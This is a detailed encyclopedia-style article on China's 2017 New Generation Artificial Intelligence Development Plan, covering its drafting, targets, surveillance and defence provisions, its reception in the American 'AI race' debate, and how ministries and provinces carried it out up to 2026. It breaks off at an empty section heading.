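# China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

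## Drafting and goals of the plan, 2015 to July 2017

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) is the Chinese government's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 20 July 2017 as document No. 35 of that year. It contains goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in research, industry, public services, policing, defence and regulation. The best-known goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

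The State Council, headed in 2017 by Premier Li Keqiang, oversees China's ministries and provincial governments, and a document of this kind is an instruction to them. The covering notice of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) went to every provincial government and every ministry with the words "please carefully implement". Companies and citizens are in a different position because the plan is not a statute. China's legislature never voted on it, and it contains no offences or penalties. Its provisions on companies usually use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "guide". At a briefing on 21 July, the vice minister of science and technology, Li Meng, called the plan a "guiding document" (指导性文件), according to the Chinese transcript published by the State Council Information Office (2017). The English title of the government's own summary,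 the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), also uses the word "guideline".

The plan also has no budget of its own. The State Council told ministries to use existing funds and research bases, and to attract private capital with public money and tax breaks. According to DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), ministries were to check progress through annual assessments and a mid-term evaluation. Ministries and provinces that fall short face no sanction.

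The plan carries weight because of the rank of the people who approved it. Li Meng told reporters that it had been approved by both the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of leaders at the top of the Communist Party, and the State Council's executive meeting. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, warned readers against dismissing such plans as mere paper, since officials spend real political capital on drafting them. They added that some phrases are included only to placate parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus. Any single line is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to carry it out.

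The Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for implementing the plan and got a new office for the purpose. Creemers and colleagues thought the ministry was losing influence at the time and saw the plan as a way for science officials to stay relevant, because it ties AI to nearly every other research programme the state was running.

### How the plan came about

Before the 2017 plan, the government published a smaller, three-year AI plan in May 2016, available in English as the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It was meant to carry out the State Council's 2015 guiding opinions on "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread internet technology through the rest of the economy. The government wanted China's technology and industry to reach international parity overall by 2018, with several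 world-leading AI companies in key fields and an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. Seven of the plan's nine projects were about products: smart homes, cars, unmanned craft, security equipment, phones and other terminals, wearable devices and robots. The other two dealt with core technology and with shared data and computing platforms.

The 2017 plan repeated some of this almost word for word, including the lines on AI security demonstrations in suitable communities and cities and on smarter security equipment in key public places. The differences matter more, because in 2016 basic theory got only a few lines within an industrial project, defence had no section, and the overall aim was to catch up.

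In March 2016, two months before the three-year plan came out, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) counted the match among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations of AI. Pan Yunhe is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an elite body of engineers that advises the government, so people close to the drafting were clearly thinking about the match. It is harder to say whether the match influenced the leadership, since nobody mentioned AlphaGo at the official briefing.

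According to Li Meng, Xu Kuangdi, a former mayor of Shanghai, and a group of fellow academicians proposed in July 2016 that China launch a major AI research programme. The leadership quickly accepted and decided on both a national plan and a dedicated research project. Vice Premier Liu Yandong directed the work. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote the draft with other bodies. The academy had already organised a good deal of preparatory research. Several hundred experts from the two national academies, research universities and companies took part.

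Pan's paper appeared in the academy's journal at the end of December 2016, five months after the proposal, so it cannot have started the process. But it is the fullest public statement of the thinking that went into the plan. Pan reviewed three failures in the history of AI: the collapse of British support after a critical report in 1973, Japan's "fifth-generation" computer project, which had spent 850 million dollars by 1992 without a breakthrough, and Cyc, an American attempt to write down all of common sense by hand. He argued that in each case the research did not fit the information available around it. The internet, cheap sensors and big data had since changed that environment. The goal had also changed, from imitating a human mind inside a computer to building systems out of people, machines and networks. Pan called the new stage "AI 2.0" and defined it as a "new generation of AI",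 the phrase that became the plan's title.

He proposed five research directions for China, and all five are in the plan.

| Pan's direction (2016) | Name in DigiChina's translation of the plan | What Pan had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Big data intelligence | Turning data into knowledge and then into decisions, as with AlphaGo |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm intelligence | Many people solving problems together online, as on Wikipedia |
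| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-medium intelligence | Learning from text, images, sound and video together |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid enhanced intelligence | People and machines working as one system, as in robot-assisted surgery |
| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Autonomous intelligence systems | Self-driving vehicles, drones and automated factories |

The Chinese term translated as "swarm intelligence" in the second row (群体智能) covers what Pan called crowds, and his examples are volunteers and question-and-answer sites. The translation can mislead English readers because it brings drone swarms to mind.

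The drafters added three longer-range fields to these five: advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI. Natural language processing comes last in their separate list of eight key technologies. The phrase 通用人工智能, now the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, appears once, in a list of research topics, and DigiChina's translators rendered it as "common AI". Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. Li Meng told the briefing that experts abroad generally expected AI to be close to the human level around 2050.

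When a state television reporter asked what was new about "new generation" AI, Li listed the same five shifts as Pan's paper, in the same order and in very similar words, though he did not name Pan. He also repeated Pan's remark that such systems might read, manage and recombine human knowledge. This is good evidence that Pan's ideas reached the ministry, but it does not show that Pan wrote any of the plan.

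The public first heard of the plan in March 2017, during the legislature's annual session. In his work report, Li Keqiang called for faster development of AI. On 11 March the minister of science and technology, Wan Gang, said that Beijing was drafting a national plan and would set up a special fund for basic research and core technology. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017) reported that he did not give the size of the fund. The founders of the search company Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi were in Beijing that month urging officials to support the industry. One analyst told the newspaper that much new money was unlikely because the central government had already committed its resources elsewhere.

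The analyst had a point, judging by the final text. The government's English summary mentions an AI development fund that "should be set up". In the Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the relevant sentence encourages leading companies and industry alliances to set up funds on market terms. (DigiChina's version has "bases" here, but the Chinese word, 基金, means funds.)

Wan spoke again on 29 June at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, where Pan also gave a talk on the new generation of AI, according to Liu (2017), in *How does AI reshape the world?*. Wan said the plan was ready and would cover research capacity, applications, policies for risks such as job losses, and international cooperation. Ma and Zhang (2017), in *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*, took him to mean that it would go out for "public review". The South China Morning Post's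 *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* reported only that the plan would soon be released to the public. The State Council's notice is dated 8 July, and the plan was published on 20 July. Li Meng said that the drafters had consulted widely, but he did not mention a round of public comment.

Much of the drafting remains undocumented. The officials who presented the plan did not identify its writers or the companies whose experts took part, or give the dates on which the Standing Committee and the State Council approved it. No earlier draft is public, so readers cannot tell which passages came from the engineers and which from the ministries.

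### Diagnosis and targets

The plan has six parts: the strategic situation, overall requirements (including the goals), main tasks, resources, supporting measures, and organisation. The section on main tasks is by far the longest. Its six tasks cover a research system, a "smart economy", an "intelligent society", military-civilian integration, infrastructure, and a set of major research projects.

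The first part of the plan gave a fairly frank assessment of China's position in AI. It ranked China second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI, called it a world leader in speech and image recognition, and listed its data, large demand and open market as advantages. But it also said that China lacked major original results and trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software. It added that Chinese companies and institutes had no internationally influential "ecosystem" around them, and that top talent was "far from meeting demand".

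Li Meng still placed China in the world's first tier. When asked what held it back, he talked mostly about talent. *Push for AI to strengthen global links* (Zhang, 2017) reported that he called the "severe lack of AI professionals" the biggest gap between China and the leaders. At the briefing, he also noted that AI was not yet a first-level discipline in Chinese universities.

From there the plan's goals become more ambitious in three steps. Each step also includes laws and ethical norms, and from 2025 the goals include a capacity to assess the safety of AI.

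| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with advanced world levels | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

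The core industry consists, roughly, of firms whose main product is AI, and the related industries are those that use it. Under the plan's targets, the core industry would grow steadily, by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025, as it rose from 150 billion to 400 billion yuan, and by about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030, as it reached 1 trillion yuan. The related industries would grow much less evenly, by 38% a year until 2025 and 15% a year after that. So the drafters expected AI to spread through the rest of the economy fastest in the early 2020s.

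These rates are demanding, but ordinary for a young industry in a country whose economy was then growing by nearly 7% a year. A bigger difficulty is that the plan gives no figure for 2017, so nobody could work out how much growth the 2020 target required. It also contains no statistical definition of either category, which gives whoever does the counting a large say in whether China meets any of the targets.

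DigiChina translates the plan's headline goal for 2030 as "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. Because 主要 can mean "main", "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, the phrase could mean either the main centre or one of several. *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "a major center". The government's English summary uses the even weaker "a global innovation center". The more modest reading is defensible as a translation, though state media also had an obvious reason to prefer it.

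The plan aims to make China the primary centre of AI innovation, meaning the place where most of the important work happens. "Dominate" is the wrong word for this goal because it implies power over others in the field, while a primary centre leaves room for strong research elsewhere. Nothing in the plan is about holding other countries back, and several passages invite foreign companies to open laboratories in China and encourage Chinese firms to work with leading groups abroad. The plan does mention gaining the dominant hand (主导权) in international technological competition once, but as a description of what developed countries are trying to do.

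The rest of the plan's language still shows that China wanted to be first in AI. By 2030, the country is to be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", with an industry at the world's leading level.

### Research, policing and defence

The plan's research side is labelled "1+N". The "1" is a new national project solely for AI, covering basic theory and technologies that many applications share, with Pan's five directions at its core. The "N" stands for AI-related work in existing programmes, including those for chips and basic software, brain science, quantum computing, robotics and big data, as well as National Natural Science Foundation grants. The plan had no budget, but it could still direct money because ministries were to shift existing programmes towards AI.

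The new project joined a list of large science projects running to 2030. Wan had counted 15 of them in March (Zhang 2017, *Major science innovation projects set for this year*), and Li Meng told the July briefing that there were now 16. Central and local government, companies and private investors were all to pay for the new project. Li said the state would take on the core, long-range work and leave the rest to business.

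The plan has a section on AI in policing, which also covers food safety and early warning of earthquakes and floods. The State Council asked for security and police products that combine sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, and for monitoring platforms for community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. Li Meng gave the example of surveillance cameras, saying that officials mostly consulted them after something had gone wrong and that AI could warn them beforehand.

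In the section on China's strategic situation, the drafters wrote that AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and is irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. In other sections, they proposed using AI to help courts collect evidence and analyse cases, and using it with blockchain to support a new "social credit system". Creemers and colleagues noted that Chinese authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents.

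The section on military-civilian integration is a single paragraph with no targets, dates or sums of money. It calls for regular contact between universities, companies and the defence industry, and for technology transfer in both directions. It lists command decisions, war-gaming ("military deduction" in DigiChina's English) and defence equipment as uses for AI. Civilian researchers are to take part in major defence projects, and the two sides are to share standards and research platforms. Defence also appears in the guiding principles, which make the integration of AI with "the economy, society and national defense" the main line of the plan. When Li Meng went through the six tasks for the press, he described this one as strengthening AI's support for national security, without using the phrase "military-civilian integration".

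The first question that day came from a Phoenix Television reporter, who asked what the plan meant for America's exclusive lead in AI. Li replied that China had not issued it to challenge any country, and that it followed from trends in technology and China's own economic and social needs. Xinhua's English report gave the first point as "not aimed at challenging the international status of certain countries". Another vice minister, Wang Zhigang, gave Chen, Yu and Hu an interview the same day (*科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*), with a headline about building a first-mover advantage and seizing the strategic initiative.

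The text supports Li's point about needs, listing an ageing population, pressure on the environment and slower growth among the reasons for the plan. But the drafters also called AI "a new focus of international competition" and measured China's progress at every stage against the world's leading level. Meeting the 2030 goal would therefore change the relative standing of the countries then ahead of China.

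## Reception abroad from August 2017

In the first days after the plan's release, readers who didn't know Chinese had to rely on summaries, which could be muddled. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), for example, gives 2030 in its text as the date for becoming "a major center" of AI. The plan gives no starting figure for the industry's size, but Caixin cited an iiMedia Research estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for China's AI industry in 2017. Against that estimate, the plan's core-industry target for 2020 was a tenfold increase in three years.

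DigiChina published its full translation on 1 August 2017. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania. They first called the document the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work, and left the rest unchanged. Both names are still used in English.

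Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo of the Foundation for Law and International Affairs produced a rival translation of the State Council's text. They translated China's goal for 2030 as becoming "the major" innovation centre of the world, where DigiChina used "the world's primary". Their version is rougher. For instance, it renders the Communist Party's "two centennial goals", which refer to two 100th anniversaries, as "two hundred years" goals. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on China, used DigiChina's translation when it reprinted the plan in 2021. Its page for the reprint, *In Their Own Words*, still has the old "Next Generation" title.

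### Three readings from four translators

The commentary Creemers and colleagues published with the translation has three parts because the translators split up to write it and came to different views.

According to Creemers, the Communist Party leadership plans by identifying one main tension in Chinese society and deriving from it a cascade of smaller problems for officials to solve. In 2017 that tension was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity, and AI was the latest tool for solving the resulting problems. An earlier tool was "informatization", the drive to put government and the economy online. It had several conflicting purposes and a mixed record. Internet use grew quickly, but officials neglected security and compatibility. Creemers expected similar trouble with AI because the plan was "not a moonshot", which would have a simple, clear objective. The plan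 reminded him of a list for Santa and contained little on how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He thought Beijing was mostly concerned with its own problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city traffic and the conduct of civil servants, and that it was a mistake to see the plan as a ploy for world domination.

Triolo and Webster looked at the officials behind the plan, particularly a science ministry trying to stay relevant. They doubted that government scientists and planners would really lead Chinese AI, since private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They expected Chinese firms to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, perhaps with no help from a plan. They also questioned what it would mean for one country to lead in AI, since a company with unmatched Chinese-language software cannot simply sell it in other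 languages, and self-driving cars need detailed maps of wherever they drive. They were more impressed by the passages on law and ethics, which they called an "uncommonly foresighted approach", and they wanted the United States and the European Union to develop rules that reflected their own values.

Kania took the plan's ambitions most seriously because she saw a detailed agenda with sustained attention and significant funding behind it, rather than rhetoric alone. The drafters had been candid about China's weaknesses and had proposed remedies, including recruitment programmes and new AI degrees to address the shortage of talent, and acquisitions and laboratories abroad to reduce reliance on foreign technology. They were also betting on fields such as brain-inspired computing, where a breakthrough might change the direction of AI. Kania thought China could therefore lead the technology's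 next stage, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She expected the People's Liberation Army to try to use civilian advances for command and equipment, but warned that moving a breakthrough from one domain to another is not always straightforward.

Her case is weakest on funding, because the plan had no budget of its own. But nothing in the other two parts contradicts her view that the intent was serious. Creemers, too, expected Beijing to put considerable resources into carrying out the plan.

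### The plan in the American debate about a race

People in Washington soon cited the plan as evidence that the United States was in a race. On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke at a summit on AI and security organised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon. According to the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said he had read China's strategy and that it was "pretty simple": China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He stressed that this came from the Chinese government itself.

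Eric Schmidt's summary of the plan was only partly accurate. He said that China would have caught up with the United States by 2020, would be better by 2025 and would dominate by 2030. "Caught up" is a fair summary of the 2020 goal, but for 2025 the State Council wanted only "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading, a much smaller aim than surpassing the United States. For 2030 it wanted China to lead and to be the primary centre of innovation; domination was Schmidt's word. His own forecast was also slower than the timetable he described. Asked how the two countries would compare in five years, he said he assumed that the American lead would last that long and that China would then "possibly" be at about the same level.

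Schmidt used the plan to press for changes in US policy. He complained that the United States had no national strategy, and he called for more research funding and for visas for foreign computer scientists, including Iranians. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington and led to the founding of NASA, and said he did not care whether fear or leadership got the country moving. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), two professors who consulted on the plan had made the same comparison, calling AlphaGo's 2016 victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Their account is better evidence of the match's influence than anything said at the official briefing.

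Schmidt's summary became less accurate within days as the press repeated it. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the Chinese timetable as his own prediction, though it also noted that he disliked the term "arms race". The Washington Examiner ran the story as "Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence" and reported that China aimed to overtake the United States as early as 2020, although the plan was civilian and aimed only to catch up by then. The Pentagon's own news service focused on the department's needs. Its article, *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017), opened with Schmidt's warning that the department must invest in AI or risk being uncompetitive.

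A month later, CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) urged the United States to match the Chinese effort. In a 2019 report for Congress, quoted in Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), the analyst Sayler wrote that most analysts saw a "distinct advantage" in China's "unified, whole-of-government effort". The US government was also pursuing AI, though commentators often contrasted China's effort with an American approach that left AI to the market. The Congressional Research Service had counted around 140 AI projects at the CIA alone, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2019 to 2021.

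Some commentators who made the race argument misunderstood how the plan came about. The science minister had announced in March 2017 that Beijing was already drafting it, but Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie that May as the galvanising moment after which the government mobilised the nation to dominate AI. He noted that the plan came out less than two months after the match.

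Other specialists objected that China was not actually ahead. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had surpassed the United States. They pointed out that it trailed in university programmes, qualified faculty, the number of AI companies and advanced chips. (Even so, their table of policy documents describes the plan as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030".)

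Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the gap in AI capability between the United States and China. He divided capability into four parts: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each part, he used proxy measures to calculate each country's share of the world total. The United States scored 33 out of 100 and China 17. China led only in data, which would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other parts for the two countries to score equally. Ding called this a first-cut estimate, limited to measures with reliable figures for both countries.

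In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen cited a Tsinghua University study that ranked China first in AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital. The same study ranked it eighth in top talent, with 977 people compared with 5,518 in the United States. Allen reported that Chinese leaders believed they had joined the world's "first echelon" by mid-2018, well before the plan's target of 2020, and he agreed.

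### Who is in charge

The weakest part of the race argument has proved to be its claim of a unified national effort. Ding listed this claim among four myths about Chinese AI. He argued that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, and that many had started before the State Council did. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Kania took a similar view in *China's embrace of AI*, an article written for the European Council on Foreign Relations after September 2018. She called it a "common misconception among Westerners" that the state was the main driver, and described a more market-oriented approach with strong state support.

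*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls et al., 2020) explained how a plan without orders or a budget could still influence officials and companies. It repeated the analyst Matt Sheehan's description of the plan as a "wish list" and added that the plan's endorsement of AI made local projects less risky for the officials who backed them. Provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion largely on economic results, so they have good reason to adopt Beijing's priorities. They also expect Beijing to bail them out if a project fails, which encourages waste. Large companies were offered more explicit incentives. Baidu took on self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities and Tencent medical imaging, in return for easier finance and preference in bidding for contracts.

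Zeng went furthest, arguing that the plan originated in the provinces. He cited a 2018 report by Yiou, which found that 14 provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. In his account, the central government then raised these local efforts to the national level, and provinces relabelled their existing plans to collect the benefits. He described China's AI push as largely a scramble for resources, with provinces competing for the same engineers, investors and companies, although it looked from abroad like a concerted national effort.

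Zeng has strong evidence of competition but weaker evidence about who started it. His example of an early local plan is Guangdong's plan for intelligent manufacturing, which he dates to February 2016. By then the central government had already launched two campaigns on similar subjects, Made in China 2025 (an industrial strategy) and Internet Plus. The Tsinghua researchers whom Allen cited found that Made in China 2025 was the most important policy behind regional governments' AI policies. Some of Zeng's early provincial plans may therefore have been responses to an earlier document from Beijing. This does not support the idea of tight central command, but it makes "bottom-up" too simple a description as well.

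### Domestic aims and rivalry

Ding and Zeng both gave more weight to China's economy than to its position in the world. Ding called economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind Chinese AI, but allowed that Beijing might see AI strategy partly as a contest with the United States. Zeng considered geopolitical advantage an "add-on" and pointed out that the plan's numerical targets are all for the size of the industry. The targets are some evidence for this view, but an industry's output is also much easier to measure than a country's standing.

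Allen's emphasis was different. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, met diplomats, military researchers and executives, and concluded that the leadership, including President Xi Jinping, saw AI as critical to both military and economic power. In October 2018 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen leaders, and repeated two aims that Allen found in the plan and in Made in China 2025: to lead the world in AI and to depend less on foreign technology.

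Allen also heard much worry about an arms race. One official told him that AI might make states more willing to attack because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. People at diplomatic conferences have reason to sound cooperative, and Allen did not take everything he heard at face value. He noted that China was exporting armed drones with considerable autonomy. It had also backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would be useless.

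Some of the textual evidence for a military reading of the plan is weaker than it appears. Roberts and colleagues wrote that the plan urges "leapfrog developments" in military capabilities, and Allen likewise tied its "historic opportunity" to leapfrogging in national security. In DigiChina's translation, both phrases appear in one sentence, which lists national security alongside economic and social development and applies "leapfrog development" to the nation's competitiveness as a whole. Roberts and colleagues also quoted the plan as making AI "a major strategy to enhance national competitiveness and protect national security", but in the original that phrase describes what "the world's major developed countries" are doing. The drafters went on to argue that China must respond in kind, so the quotation misrepresents the plan's wording more than its intent.

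Allen and Zeng can both be right, because much of their disagreement comes from describing the aims of different groups. Allen was writing about China's leaders. Zeng accepted that the central leadership thinks about great-power competition, and quoted Xi calling AI an "important strategic handhold" in it, but argued that the provinces and companies doing most of the work care about money.

### Targets, and later uses of the plan

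Most specialists have given the plan's dates much less weight than Schmidt, who treated them as a schedule. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, an October 2019 report by 14 specialists, credited Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers with "remarkable efforts" since 2017, but suggested that the drafters might admit their targets were "educated guesses". In the report's essays on the gap between plans and practice, Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner wrote about China's continuing dependence on foreign technology, Jordan Schneider about a possible "AI winter", and Karman Lucero about how planning and political tightening could together obstruct AI governance.

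The provincial targets support the idea that the national targets were signals. Zeng added up the 2020 core-industry targets of the 11 provincial governments that had set one and got 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone would have met it. If Beijing had assigned quotas, the provincial total would have been closer to the national target. Provincial leaders were using big numbers to show enthusiasm, which also means they had taken the signal seriously.

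More recent work usually treats the plan as the start of a longer history. Luong (2024), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, cited the plan's call for state and non-state actors to support the government's AI goals. She asked for "accurate, evidence-based assessments" of Chinese technology and for carefully scoped limits on American investment in Chinese military AI. Kania had expected friction in 2017 over Chinese investment in American start-ups, and by 2024 Washington was also worried about American investment in China.

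The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from the plan's release to early 2020 a "Go-Go Era" of ambitious goals, heavy investment and very little regulation. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, places the plan in the history of a state-led pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his account, Xi's 2018 Politburo session put the plan into operation and treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. The plan barely mentions general AI, so Johnson's case for the link depends more on later developments, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. He also describes technology planning as "increasingly centralized", so Ding and Zeng's description of a loose system may no longer fit how China runs AI policy.

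By 2026 analysts also had the newer 15th Five-Year Plan, which, like the 2017 plan, runs to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* on the newer plan introduced it as the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

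## Carrying out the research and industry goals, 2017 to 2026

On 15 November 2017, four months after the plan came out, the Ministry of Science and Technology held a meeting to start carrying it out. That day the government set up a promotion office that brought together 15 ministries and commissions. It also set up a strategic advisory committee of 27 people under Pan Yunhe, whose five research directions are in the plan. Sixteen of the other members were academicians like Pan. CSET, which profiled all 27, lists five from industry: Min Wanli of Alibaba, Wang Haifeng of Baidu, Yao Xing of Tencent, Hu Yu of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and Yu Kai of the chip start-up Horizon Robotics.

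There is little public record of the committee's activities. CSET found Chinese press reports of only one event after the launch that all the members attended, a work conference in February 2019. Min told a business newspaper that the members' job was to give the government strategic guidance, particularly on the AI industry.

The science ministry also named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as a "national team". Matt Sheehan pointed out in MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) that this designation mostly recognised a position the companies already held.

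### Ministry plans and research money

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan with much more exact targets than the State Council's. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry wanted Chinese speech recognition to be 96% accurate by 2020, translation between Chinese and English to be over 85% accurate, and face recognition in complex, moving scenes to be right more than 90% of the time. It wanted AI chips for cloud computing to perform 128 trillion operations a second, and smart televisions to have over 90% of the market. Some of the targets are less precise than they look. For example, medical imaging software was to have a detection rate above 95% and a false negative rate below 1%, but a system that misses fewer than 1% of cases must detect more than 99%.

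To address the talent shortage that Li Meng had complained about, the Ministry of Education issued an action plan for universities in April 2018. It called for 50 AI schools or research institutes by 2020, and 100 degree programmes combining AI with another subject.

The science ministry paid for the plan's central research project through calls for proposals. Its 2020 call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks, or about 25 million yuan per task over three to five years. Five tasks were in basic theory, eleven in shared technologies such as translation and drone swarms, one in chips, and five in applications for factories and hospitals. For every yuan of central money, applicants had to find at least two yuan elsewhere for shared technologies and applications, and at least one for chips. Basic theory had no such condition, in line with the division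 of costs Li Meng had described.

The ministry also allowed for some competition. If the two best proposals for a task had similar scores but clearly different technical approaches, it could fund both and decide after a first stage how to continue. For an open-ended task on machine-learning theory, it would support up to ten projects, all led by researchers born in 1980 or later.

The list of tasks is a good record of what officials expected to matter. Three of the 22 concerned neural networks modelled on the brain, or chips for them. One basic-theory task was about language, and its aims included a "general language model" (通用语言模型). But the ministry wanted researchers to build on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them, and it limited each project to two institutions. In the same year, the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with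 175 billion parameters trained on huge amounts of ordinary text.

### How the plan worked through local governments

Sheehan thought most foreign readers had focused on the wrong part of the plan. In English, its section on strategic objectives has 530 words and its section on tasks has 6,704. World leadership by 2030 is too abstract a goal for a mayor to act on, but the tasks include hundreds of specific things, such as maritime robots and smart parcel sorting. Creemers had criticized the plan by comparing it to a list for Santa, but Sheehan thought the plan worked through that list.

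In his account, local officials learn from the State Council's endorsement that AI projects may help them win promotion. They look through the list for something that suits their area, then use subsidies, government purchases and demonstration projects to get companies to build it. Those companies gain customers and data, which attract more start-ups and investors. Beijing does not direct the individual projects, and it accepts that officials will waste a lot of money, in the hope that enough projects succeed.

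Sheehan gave examples of what local governments had announced. Officials in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, worked with Baidu to demonstrate self-driving vehicles. Police in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that set up there. The fund was 14 times the size of the science ministry's 2020 call, although announced venture funds do not always raise or spend the full amount.

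Before the plan, local governments already spent more on science and technology than the central government did. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reported that the local share of public spending in this area rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016.

Sheehan made exceptions for chips and military work, where he saw more direction from Beijing. He also expected the wish-list method to work better for the economic goals than for the scientific ones, because subsidies can speed up the adoption of a proven technology but cannot reliably produce a breakthrough.

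Sheehan later renamed the mechanism "call-and-response" and was more specific about when it works. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (2025), he writes that local governments need spare cash, and private investors need to believe that following the government's lead will make them rich. China met both conditions in 2017. He thinks documents like these have most of their effect in the first two years or so.

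The largest study of the provinces' response supports much of this. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh collected 580 provincial policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2022, compared the provinces' goals with the State Council's, and looked for combinations of local conditions that went with a faster or fuller response. The conditions were the strength of a province's companies, the strength of its universities, its income per head and its political weight in Beijing.

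By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued a long-term AI plan that cited the national one. The provincial plans left out most of the geopolitics. The national plan mentions competition or competitiveness 14 times, national security eight times and defence 11 times. All the provincial plans together mention them 11, four and 14 times, and many of the mentions of defence came from provinces with large arms industries, such as Shaanxi. Anhui's planners were worried about competition from other Chinese provinces. Provincial governments also wrote far more about applications than about basic theory, which the State Council had identified as a national weakness.

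Some provinces adapted the plan to their location. Guangxi, a relatively poor region on the border with Vietnam, presented itself as a base for AI cooperation with Southeast Asia. It issued 20 AI policies, more than many richer provinces, and held the first China-ASEAN summit on AI in 2019.

The study's findings on speed are weaker. The researchers concluded that provinces with strong companies and political weight but weaker universities responded faster, and gave Anhui as one of four examples. But in their data Anhui took 623 days, longer than 17 other provinces, and the date they give for its plan would make the delay over 1,100 days. They also suggest that poorer provinces moved quickly by copying the national text. Guizhou took 70 days and Jiangxi 81, which fits, but wealthy Zhejiang took only 136. Beijing is the slowest in the data, at nearly six years, only because the study did not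 count an earlier city policy. Zeng had already found a 2020 industry target for Beijing.

A citation also cannot show what a province would have done without the national plan, and Zeng's evidence of relabelled local plans applies here too.

### Did the plan cause the boom?

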